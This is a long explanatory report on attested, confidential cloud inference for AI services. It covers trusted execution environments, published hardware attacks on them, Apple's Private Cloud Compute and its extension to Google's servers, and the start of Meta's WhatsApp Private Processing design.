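# Verifiable, attested cloud inference for AI services: who has adopted it and why

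## How attested inference works and what it cannot guarantee

Attested inference runs a trained AI model in the cloud ("inference" means running a model) and lets the user's device check which software will process a prompt before sending it. The check depends on server chips that encrypt a program's memory and sign statements about the software they have loaded. If all the parts work as designed, the company that runs the service cannot read users' prompts. Apple deployed the first large system of this kind in 2024. Meta, Google, the Canadian model developer Cohere and several small specialist companies have since built their own versions, and OpenAI has run a limited test. These designs differ in how much an outsider can verify, and the differences are hard to judge without knowing how the hardware works and what it cannot protect.

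### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Online services already use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, to protect a prompt on its way to the server, and disk encryption to protect any stored copy. But the server normally has to decrypt the prompt to run a model on it. It converts the text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, the billions of values set during training. This arithmetic requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on encrypted data, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed that services need.

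Every prompt spends some time in readable form in a server's memory, so its privacy depends on who can read that memory. Cloud companies usually divide a physical machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read and change everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, lists the parties who could exploit that power: the cloud operator, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, and an insider with enough privileges.

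Companies try to restrain such people with background checks, access audits and divided networks, and they make contractual promises to customers. A common one is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts or responses after a request. ZDR helps because nobody can later steal or demand a record that does not exist. But the provider can still read the prompt while the model processes it, and the customer cannot see whether the provider deletes it. An engineer who turns on detailed logging to trace a fault could break the promise without anyone outside noticing. Asad and colleagues describe the alternative as a move from a contractual perimeter, which depends on the operator's policies, to a cryptographic perimeter, which the chip enforces.

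### Keeping the machine's owner out

That second perimeter relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read. Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, shield part of a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, shield an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

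In AMD's version of this isolation, a small security processor sits on the same chip as the main processor cores and starts before them. It generates a separate encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. The chip's memory controller uses that key to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to the memory modules, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data there and cannot access the key.

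Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor still chooses which physical page backs each address the guest uses, so it could swap two pages or restore an old one without being able to read either. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which guest owns each page, and the hardware checks it when software accesses that memory. If the hypervisor tampers with a page, the guest gets an error. The hypervisor can still deny the virtual machine resources or shut it down, and AMD does not guarantee availability.

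Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. With an ordinary GPU, a prompt that is safe inside the CPU's TEE would become readable on the connection to the GPU or in the GPU itself, where debugging features can dump memory. A confidential GPU prevents this by joining the TEE and proving its identity and state. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large generative models, treats the connection to an NVIDIA H100 as untrusted at first in its threat model. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings, and the confidential virtual machine must obtain the resulting signed token to confirm that the GPU is configured as expected.

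NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs follow the same approach. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU boots into a confidential state, and encryption covers both its link to the CPU and the fast links between GPUs. The encrypted links between GPUs matter for models too large for one GPU. A remote client checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain has passed verification. This protection slows the system somewhat. A cheaper option is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE without encrypting the link between them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure.

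The same machinery can also protect the model. A developer can store the weights encrypted and have a key server release the decryption key only to a TEE that has proved its state, so that a cloud company can host the model without being able to copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these aims as independent, so a system may hide the user's data, the weights, or both. They also note that RAND, a research organisation, strongly recommends confidential computing for securing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. A company may therefore have reasons to buy this hardware that have little to do with its customers' privacy.

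### One request from start to finish

Before any user connects, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine, and the security processor computes a hash of its initial contents. This hash, called the measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. Without it, an operator could add a line of code that copies every prompt to a file, and the service would look the same from outside.

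A measurement is only a string of characters that any computer could send, so the security processor puts it in a report and signs the report with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker, which lets a remote client tell a genuine processor from software imitating one. This exchange is called remote attestation. In a sound design, the client also supplies a fresh random number, which the processor includes in the signed report. Otherwise, an operator could change the machine and keep presenting an old report.

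The client now knows that genuine hardware is running software with a certain fingerprint, or measurement. It compares this measurement with its reference values, the list of measurements it accepts as genuine. If only the operator sees this list, the operator could add a doctored version of the software for one afternoon, or send a special list to one person's phone. A transparency log, a public record of approved software to which entries can only be added, makes this much harder. A well-designed client refuses any machine whose measurement is not in the log. The operator can still release bad software, but only in public, where researchers may find it.

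The client encrypts the prompt only after checking the attestation report, using a public key that the TEE generated and that the signed report ties to that TEE. The matching private key never leaves the TEE and disappears when the machine restarts, as Bednar explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. If the report did not cover the key, the client could check one machine and send its prompt to another. In a more common arrangement, the provider's front-end servers decrypt incoming traffic and pass it to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count this as sharing the data with the service provider, since the prompt is decrypted before it reaches the protected area. When a request passes through several machines, each one has to check the next, and the client relies on the first machine's attested code to do that properly.

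The encrypted prompt travels through an anonymising relay, a third party that forwards requests while hiding the sender's network address from the provider. The relay can see the address but cannot read the prompt. Without a relay, an attacker inside the provider could steer one person's requests to a machine that the attacker had tampered with. The relay forces the attacker to compromise the system broadly to be sure of catching that person's requests. This property, called non-targetability, is one of the five requirements that Apple set for its own system. It fails if the relay and the provider combine their data, so a separate company should run the relay.

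Inside the TEE, the software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the response to a key the client supplied. Sending the response unencrypted would remove most of the protection gained by encrypting the prompt, because a response usually reveals what the prompt asked.

Finally the software discards the prompt and the response. This step depends on the measured software having no instruction to keep the data or send it elsewhere, not on a special circuit, so somebody can check the retention promise by inspecting the code. If the software kept copies, a later flaw could expose months of conversations instead of only the ones in progress.

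### What an attestation leaves open

The central limit of attestation is that a measurement is, in Asad and colleagues' words, "identity, not behavior". The hardware will report the fingerprint of a backdoored program, or of an honest program with a serious bug, as accurately as that of a sound one. An attacker who can send the buggy program a malicious input may be able to take it over, and memory encryption does not prevent this because the attacker then controls the program from inside. AI services run a lot of code within the protected area, including an operating system, drivers and large machine-learning libraries. All of it belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

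Attestation also does not prove that an answer is correct. It gives the user good grounds to believe that a particular program produced the response without interference from the host, but the model may still be mistaken and the program may still contain arithmetic errors. The user may not even know which model ran. The measurement covers the software the machine loaded at launch, and unless that software checks the weights against a separate fingerprint, an operator could substitute a smaller, cheaper model without changing the measurement.

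Bednar found several such gaps when auditing the encrypted service of Venice, an AI company that routes these requests through a TEE operated by another firm, Phala. The hardware reports were sound as far as Bednar followed them. But the first machine in the chain assembled its code at startup using a stored cache, and a fixed, fully measured program would have given a clearer result. The attestation could not show whether someone had inserted an administrator's login key. The approved settings allowed error logs that might contain fragments of failed requests, and the attestation did not measure the weights or the serving software. Bednar still considers the attestation substantially better evidence than an ordinary promise not to log, which seems fair. But most users will never see these details if their client reports only "attestation passed".

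Much of the value of attestation therefore depends on whether anyone independent has read the software. Publishing the source code helps, but the chip measures the compiled program, which can differ from the source. If one party controls the compilation, the others must trust that it added nothing. The best remedy is a reproducible build, which always produces the identical file from the same source, so an outsider can repeat it and compare the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept two weaker substitutes: comparing source and program with analysis tools, or relying on a file that a third party has already vetted. If a service publishes neither its source nor its compiled programs, the client can verify a program's fingerprint without knowing what the program does.

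Operators have to patch their software, so clients must accept new measurements with each release, and the operator normally proposes them. A transparency log records each change but does not review it, so a harmful version could serve requests for some time before anyone looked. An attacker can also start an old release with a known vulnerability and exploit it, if a client, or a server that hands out decryption keys, still accepts that release. Anyone who can edit the rules for releasing keys can in effect decrypt whatever those keys protect, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this includes the cloud company hosting an ordinary key-management service.

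Encryption hides the content of a request, but the operator still learns when it arrives, how long it is and roughly how much computing it takes. A paid service usually needs to know which account to charge, which can restore the link to a person that the relay has removed. Data can also leave the protected area for legitimate reasons, for instance when a model runs a web search. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* places network connections between applications outside the trust boundary, and application developers have to secure those channels themselves.

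Relying on an attestation report requires trusting the chip maker. The client has to assume that AMD, for example, built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and writes firmware without exploitable holes. Adding a confidential GPU means trusting NVIDIA as well. Asad and colleagues call this an exchange of trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. Bednar thinks it is a good exchange because Intel would wreck its reputation if it gave a small inference company the means to forge reports. That argument is persuasive when the chip maker and the service provider are separate firms with different interests, but less so when one company is both, as Apple is. It also does not cover what a government might compel a chip maker to do.

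Finally, AMD's design assumes that the cloud operator will not physically attack the hardware, even though it treats the operator as an adversary in managing the software. Asad and colleagues observe that in current clouds one company typically manages the software and controls physical access to the hardware. This may be tolerable for a bank that rents servers. It is awkward for attested inference, because users are told that even the provider cannot read their prompts, while the provider, or a cloud company it has hired, has physical access to the servers.

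### Published attacks on the hardware

Academic groups tested that assumption repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device called Battering RAM for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's and AMD's technology. Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, the WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

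*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory module and the motherboard. The paper puts the price of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the machine's operating system kernel. On Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, the researchers obtained the secret that signs attestation reports, which let them make any computer pass as a genuine TEE. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine.

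Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU's own protections. They presented their forged Intel report alongside a genuine GPU report from a different computer, then ran AI software without protection while it passed NVIDIA's attestation. The attack shows how much the combined check depends on the Intel report, its weaker half.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirmed that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that AMD planned no mitigation for the same reason. A general software fix may not be possible. To increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, Intel switched to simpler encryption that always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled text.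 Intel has indicated that an update cannot change this in existing chips. AMD's designs share the weakness. In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that requires a device costing under $200, brief access to the machine and control of its software. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes it as effective against both Intel's and AMD's current protections.

AMD sometimes protects against more than its stated limits require. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates against a physical-access attack on the security processor. AMD's firmware also now checks at startup for one kind of memory manipulation that researchers had demonstrated.

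The threat that physical attacks pose to an ordinary user of attested inference is a matter of judgement. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, defines the goal economically, as making access by the operator not worth attempting. Cheap equipment makes an attack more worthwhile, but an attacker also needs to enter a guarded data centre, control the right server and escape notice. Non-targetability helps against a single tampered machine, since a chosen victim's requests will probably go elsewhere. It helps less against an attacker who has stolen a signing secret and can direct traffic to their own machines, because the secret can make a whole fleet of unprotected machines look genuine. For that reason, Chuang and colleagues suggest that clients accept only particular processors in known, secure locations. They also advise users to make sure they trust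 their cloud, although attested inference was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Software-only attacks are harder to dismiss, because these chips are meant to resist a malicious host. In January 2026 a team at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed StackWarp, an attack that let someone in control of a server run code inside a confidential virtual machine on several generations of AMD processors. AMD released mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) at ETH Zurich, describes a worse attack, in which a malicious host corrupts the way an AMD chip sets itself up and can then read and write a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability.

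The most lasting damage is to AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP. AMD's signing keys change with each firmware version so that an attacker who breaks an old version cannot impersonate a new one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from which all those keys are derived. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge its reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That reply is hard to accept, because the earlier fix was for clients to trust only reports from newer firmware, and the stolen secret makes those reports forgeable too. A cautious client would now have to refuse all Milan chips.

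Side channels are a subtler problem because the host infers secrets from traces such as timing and the use of shared processor caches, without reading them directly. *TDXRay* (2026), by researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, reports that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from Intel's confidential virtual machines in this way. According to the paper, Intel responded that programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidelines inside the TEE. AMD responded similarly to *SNPeek*, a toolkit for tracing these leaks on its processors, classing its techniques as known and out of scope and pointing to newer features that address some of them. Both responses leave it to the developers of the inference software to prevent the leaks, and a client cannot tell from a measurement how well they have done so.

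Most of these software attacks targeted AMD, but this does not show that Intel's design is stronger. Schlüter and colleagues planned to examine both designs but dropped Intel's because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes enough for outsiders to find its mistakes.

The latest two vulnerabilities, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. Both let a rogue host read data inside AMD's confidential virtual machines, and Mior also lets it alter memory and forge the signed attestation report. The Hacker News reports that AMD dated its first fixes 12 August but planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Cloud operators then have to install it. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a client can refuse machines with outdated firmware. Refusing them may leave the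 client's users without a service until the operator updates, but accepting them means sending prompts to machines with a publicly known vulnerability.

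## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its extension to Google's data centres

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple originally ran PCC in its own data centres on servers built around its own processors, so it used none of the Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware that researchers attacked in 2025 and 2026. PCC is a good reference case because Apple published a list of requirements and explained how it meant to meet each one. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google servers with Intel and NVIDIA chips, so the same requirements now have to hold on machines that Apple neither designed nor owns.

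### The five requirements on Apple's own hardware

In *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024), Apple said it distrusted ordinary cloud AI because outsiders cannot check the provider's promises or software, and because administrators repairing outages need powerful access, which they may misuse by accident and criminals try to steal. Apple argued that an iPhone largely avoids these problems because its owner controls it and researchers can examine it, so it set out to make its servers as much like iPhones as possible. Each server, or node, contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards encryption keys, and uses Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start. The operating system is a stripped-down, hardened version of the one on Apple's devices.

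**Stateless computation** means that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and deletes it once it has responded. The user's device encrypts the request directly to the keys of nodes it has already checked, so the load balancers that distribute traffic cannot read it. Nodes periodically recycle the areas of memory that handled user data, in case anything was left behind. At every restart, the Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the node's data storage and does not save the old ones, which makes anything written there earlier unreadable.

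Losing the storage keys destroys old data whatever the other software does, but deletion after each request is a weaker protection because it depends on the software working correctly. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside analysis, points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a machine to delete data.

**Enforceable guarantees** rest on technical limits rather than company policy. They are possible only if the parts that privacy depends on are few enough to analyse, so Apple kept the load balancers and gateways outside the protected area. A node can run only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. Apple also blocked just-in-time compilation, which AI software commonly uses to generate new machine code as it runs, because an attacker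 could use it to inject code. The software that controls and dispatches requests is written in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

**No privileged runtime access** means that Apple's engineers cannot bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. Apple left out remote shells (which let administrators type commands on a distant server), debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node, so engineers have less information when something breaks.

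**Non-targetability** is meant to make a captured node useless for targeting a chosen person. Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a node and enough skill to extract data while the node is processing it, and Apple does not claim that this attacker will always fail. A request carries no identifying information outside its encrypted part, and a third-party relay hides the device's network address. A single-use credential based on blind signatures proves that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. The load balancer then picks a small group of nodes without information that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request only for that group. A single captured node can therefore decrypt only a small share of the traffic, and outsiders can test the load balancer's choices statistically for signs that it is steering requests to particular nodes.

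Apple also tries to prevent attackers from tampering with nodes. During manufacture it takes high-resolution images of the components, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The node receives a certificate only after these checks, and devices refuse to send data to a node without one. Apple has since commissioned an independent audit of its controls over this process and made the report available.

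**Verifiable transparency** requires that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is what the servers run. Apple records every production release in a transparency log, and its devices refuse to send requests to nodes whose attested measurement is not in the log. Apple also promised to publish the complete compiled software image within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a related software update comes out. A release could therefore handle real prompts for weeks before anyone outside Apple examined it.

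### What outsiders can inspect

Apple first gave auditors and a few chosen researchers early access to its Private Cloud Compute materials, then opened them to everyone on 24 October 2024, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported. They included a security guide explaining how attestation and request routing work and how the system should withstand various attacks. Apple left the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader unencrypted in the software images, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

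Apple published source code for only some components, under a limited-use licence. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, these include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program that enforces the transparency check on the user's device, and the filter that decides which logs may leave a node. For everything else, researchers have to work from the compiled program, which is slower and harder.

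The most unusual part is the virtual research environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a recent Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple made small changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and to the boot process, but the programs that run on top of the kernel are identical to those on a real node. A researcher can check the log for consistency, start any published release, send prompts to a demonstration model and alter the software to see what breaks. Because the environment is a simulation, it shows only how the published software behaves, and researchers still need attestation to confirm that the servers in Apple's data centres run that software.

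Apple also offers rewards for finding flaws, with the following maximum amounts:

| Type of flaw | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| Remote access to a user's request data outside the protected area | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Ability to run unattested code | $100,000 |
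| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by Drinor Selmanaj of the security company Sentry, describes a serious flaw found through the programme that let an attacker write files with full administrator rights while a node started up. A program called darwin-init fetches the node's settings, then downloads and unpacks its software. For some types of archive, it added each file name to the destination folder's path without checking the name, so an attacker could create an archive whose file names led out of that folder and into other parts of the system. Two safeguards might have prevented this, but the function for validating the settings was empty in Apple's published source code, and the check on each bundle's fingerprint was optional.

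Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect some of the node's logs to an outside server. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), these logs contained request identifiers, timings and token counts (a measure of text length), but Selmanaj did not show that prompts could leak. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000, the maximum it had set for attacks from a privileged network position. Selmanaj ran the demonstration in the research environment, and nobody has reported an attack on the live service.

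More worryingly, the altered node and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field that Selmanaj could inspect. The attestation identified the software correctly but apparently did not cover a settings file that changed where the logs went, so a user's device would probably have trusted the altered node. This is a gap in Apple's design, but Selmanaj found it with tools Apple had released and read the empty function in code Apple had published. A similar mistake could have lasted much longer in a service that published nothing.

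### Trail of Bits' reservations, two years on

The security consultancy Trail of Bits reviewed the design in *PCC* the week Apple announced it, working only from Apple's description. It called the conventional security work excellent and thought the effort went beyond that of most other cloud AI services. It singled out non-targetability as an idea nobody had applied to machine learning before. It also approved of the decision to avoid just-in-time compilation, a long-standing source of security holes. The review also raised reservations, which have since had differing outcomes.

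Its most basic objection was that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The objection still applies to the nodes built on Apple's chips, because Apple both makes the chips and runs the service. The outside observer and the audits make it harder to slip in a fake node, but they only check Apple's procedures and leave Apple in control of the keys.

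Trail of Bits also wanted to know what information the permitted logs contained, and Apple answered much of this by publishing the source code of its log filter. The consultancy pointed out that strict limits on logging might keep Apple's engineers from noticing when users' requests had drifted away from the data a model was trained on, which makes the model's answers worse.

Training on user data in PCC would break Apple's promise to keep nothing, because a trained model retains traces of its training data in its weights. Apple stated in its 2026 account of its models that it does not train them on users' private data or interactions. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a November paper on whether PCC can prove that Apple does not learn from certain images, points out that attestation alone cannot confirm this, because it only identifies the program. Researchers can look for training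 code in the published software images, but this would only catch Apple if software on the node kept or copied the data.

Trail of Bits also warned that attackers and researchers had tested Apple's graphics processors far less in AI work than NVIDIA's. Its researchers had recently disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let an attacker sharing a machine with a victim read the output of the victim's AI model. It affected some Apple chips but not NVIDIA's. Trail of Bits thought that non-targetability might reduce the danger, because an attacker would struggle to get onto the same machine as a chosen victim. Apple has since put its most capable model on NVIDIA hardware, but its other cloud models still run on its own chips, so the concern still applies to most of the system.

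### Why Apple turned to Google

Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud on 8 June 2026, and MacRumors reported it the same day in *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple had worked with Google on a new family of models that draws on the technology behind Gemini. Three of the models run on servers. Apple built two for its own chips, the general-purpose AFM 3 Cloud and an image model. The third, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software tools. Apple optimised it for NVIDIA's GPUs, and it runs on Google Cloud.

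An Apple speaker quoted by 9to5Mac compared the Pro model's quality to that of Google's leading Gemini models and said that Apple had extended PCC to bring the model into production. In Apple's tests, the Pro model improved overall satisfaction with text responses by roughly 10% over AFM 3 Cloud. The evidence shows that Apple needed outside hardware for this model, but Apple does not explain in its announcement whether its own chips were too slow, too few, or less convenient.

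InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the move as part of a multi-year agreement, signed in January 2026, that covers Google's models and cloud infrastructure. It also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who thinks Apple depended on Google's AI and had to find a way to run it without destroying its privacy reputation. This is one commentator's view, but it fits the order of events. It explains Apple's choice of Google better than it explains the protections, since Apple could have settled for a contract forbidding Google to keep the data. But Apple had spent two years telling customers that even its own staff could not read their requests, so a weaker promise for its most capable model would have been an obvious retreat.

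In this case, attested inference therefore spread because a customer demanded it. Google competes with Apple in phones and digital assistants and has its own attested system for consumer features, Private AI Compute, but for this project it had to meet Apple's requirements. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how the companies developed an open-source version of the software that manages the physical servers so that outsiders could inspect it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, both Google engineers, expect the improvements to benefit all of Google Cloud's customers. If so, other companies could rent infrastructure that Apple's requirements helped to shape, though Google has no obligation to run its own AI products the same way.

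### How the requirements work on Google's servers

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but changes the underlying technology. The new nodes combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Titan, a Google chip that helps verify a server's integrity at startup.

Apple departs most from ordinary confidential computing in its treatment of the host, the software that manages the physical machine. Like others, Apple relies on confidential virtual machines to keep the host out, but it also requires the host's software to meet the same rules as its own, so it must be open to inspection and give nobody privileged access. Apple does this because many attacks on Intel's and AMD's protections, including side channels, begin with control of the host. If the host's software is also fixed and attested, an attacker has to break that before starting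 on the virtual machine. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which gives researchers much more code to review.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in its PCC fleet, to guard against someone tampering with equipment or adding their own machine. The ledger could supply the list of known processors that TEE.fail advises clients to rely on, provided that machines missing from it are not trusted. Apple does not explain in its announcement how devices enforce this.

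If an attacker could leak user data by taking over a component, Apple requires that component's software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key that begins a chain of signed statements. Someone who could forge Intel's signature would therefore also need to defeat another company's hardware. Collecting one report from Intel and another from NVIDIA did not stop the TEE.fail attack, because each report described a different part of the system. Apple's rule is stricter, but it helps only if both vendors vouch for the same software on the same machine.

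The rule is also weaker against Google than against an outsider. If the two vendors for some component are Intel and Google, a dishonest Google already controls one of them, so the protection depends on Intel. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that the arrangement as a whole adds independent hardware roots, but also more vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust. This makes a forged report harder to produce but an honest firmware mistake more likely.

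Within each server, Apple keeps the attested keys in a confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input and separate from the software that handles incoming data. A dedicated process reads the raw network data for each request, and the system frequently restarts the shared software that runs the model, so an intruder cannot stay there for long. An attacker who used a malicious request to take over the software processing it might see the data passing through, but should not be able to steal the keys and use them on other requests. On Apple's own servers the Secure Enclave protects the keys, and the virtual machine does a similar job on hardware without one.

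Apple still controls which software its devices will trust. Google can run the servers, but if it changed the PCC software without Apple's approval, users' devices should refuse to send them anything. Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple, presented the arrangement at an industry conference in June 2026. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Krstić ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Level 0 relies mainly on policies, and Level 1 adds an auditable environment with measured software. Level 2 adds verifiable transparency, anonymous login and non-targetability, and Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the supply chain. Apple wrote this scale, and its top level closely resembles what Apple had just announced, so it is useful as a statement of what Apple wants other companies to copy.

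Physical custody is harder to extend to Google's data centres. Apple controls the manufacture of its own servers, seals them and checks them on arrival. In its announcement, Apple mentions the ledger for Google's machines but no equivalent of the imaging, the tamper switches or the outside observer. Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data in circumstances where Apple would have resisted. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts to hand over. A government that could compel Google to help with a physical attack on the servers would be harder to defend against, and Apple has so far published little about how it would do so.

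### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

The system was unfinished when it was announced, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. NVIDIA said in its own announcement that PCC was already using its GPUs for confidential inference. Some requests may therefore have run on Google's servers before all the protections were in place, although these would have come from people testing early software. In July, InfoQ reported that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms, the capacity or the Google Cloud regions involved.

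A new permission request that month made the position less clear. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple began asking users before certain features sent data to Google Cloud, including in some apps for the existing iOS 26. *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (MacDailyNews, 2026) lists tools that generate shapes in Apple's office apps and in its drawing app, Freeform. It adds that Google is not allowed to train its models on the data or keep it long-term.

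MacDailyNews treats these features as part of PCC's extension, but the details do not fit that description well. A ban on long-term storage is a weaker promise than keeping nothing, and Google would hardly need one for data it could not read. The requests may run inside PCC, with the contract as an extra precaution, or outside it, protected only by the contract. Users learn from the popup that their data goes to Google, but not which protection applies.

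Apple has since released iOS 27 to the public. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* describes a rebuilt Siri, still in beta with a waiting list, that sends complex requests to PCC. Users can export a report of the requests their iPhone has sent to PCC.

Apple had promised to publish all the software for the Google servers, along with research tools, access to live nodes in a research mode, and an updated security guide. It scheduled the guide and the details of the research programme for "later this year". By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of these had appeared, although Apple may have released some without attracting attention. If Apple's 90-day rule for software images applies to the preview, the earliest images were due by about September.

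Until those materials appear, the Google extension does not meet the requirement of verifiable transparency in practice, because researchers cannot examine its software or test it as Selmanaj tested the original system. A device may be able to confirm that a Google server is running software that Apple approved, but users still have to rely on Apple's description of what it built for the model that handles Apple's most demanding requests.

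## The systems Meta and Google built for consumer features

Meta had a more specific reason than Apple to build attested inference. Its messaging app, WhatsApp, uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to its messages, and Meta promises users that it cannot read them. An AI feature that sent those messages to an ordinary server would have broken that promise. Google's reason was closer to Apple's, because Google had phone features that handled personal data on the device and needed larger models than a phone can run. Meta announced its system, Private Processing, in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November.

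### Why WhatsApp could not use ordinary cloud AI

When someone asks for a summary of eighty unread messages in a group chat, their phone can decrypt all of them, but Meta judged that phones were not powerful enough for everything it wanted to offer. A model on an ordinary server would need the messages in readable form, which would have let Meta read them too, including messages from people who had never agreed to let an AI read them.

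Meta proposed sending the messages to a TEE instead, so that the model could read them but the company could not. This is weaker than encryption between two phones because a computer that Meta owns decrypts the messages, so their privacy depends on that computer's chips and software. Meta concedes that the two technologies need different guarantees.

Meta set limits on how it would use the system. The features must be optional, the app must show when it uses them, and Meta cannot start a request without some action by the user. People can also turn on Advanced Chat Privacy to keep a conversation out of AI features.

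### The path of a WhatsApp request

The fullest description of the system is Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper first published that June and last revised on 20 October 2026. Before making a request, the app gets an anonymous credential by proving to one of Meta's servers that it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp. The credential is a token it can use a limited number of times. Blinding, which Apple also uses, keeps Meta from linking the token to a person. Meta could get around this by signing each person's token with a different key, so the app checks its token against a key distributed by another company, currently the network infrastructure provider Fastly.

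Fastly also runs the anonymising relay. The app encrypts its request in two layers, and the relay removes the user's network address before passing the request to Meta. A gateway at Meta opens the outer layer, checks the token and picks a server by region and load. The gateway does not receive the user's identity and cannot open the inner layer.

The chosen server runs a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. For each connection, software inside the machine generates a new key pair and obtains an attestation report that covers the public key and a random number from the phone. The app checks the report's signature against AMD's root key, which Meta builds into the app, and rejects processors with firmware older than a set version. It also checks that Cloudflare has signed the fingerprint of each component. If any check fails, the app sends no messages.

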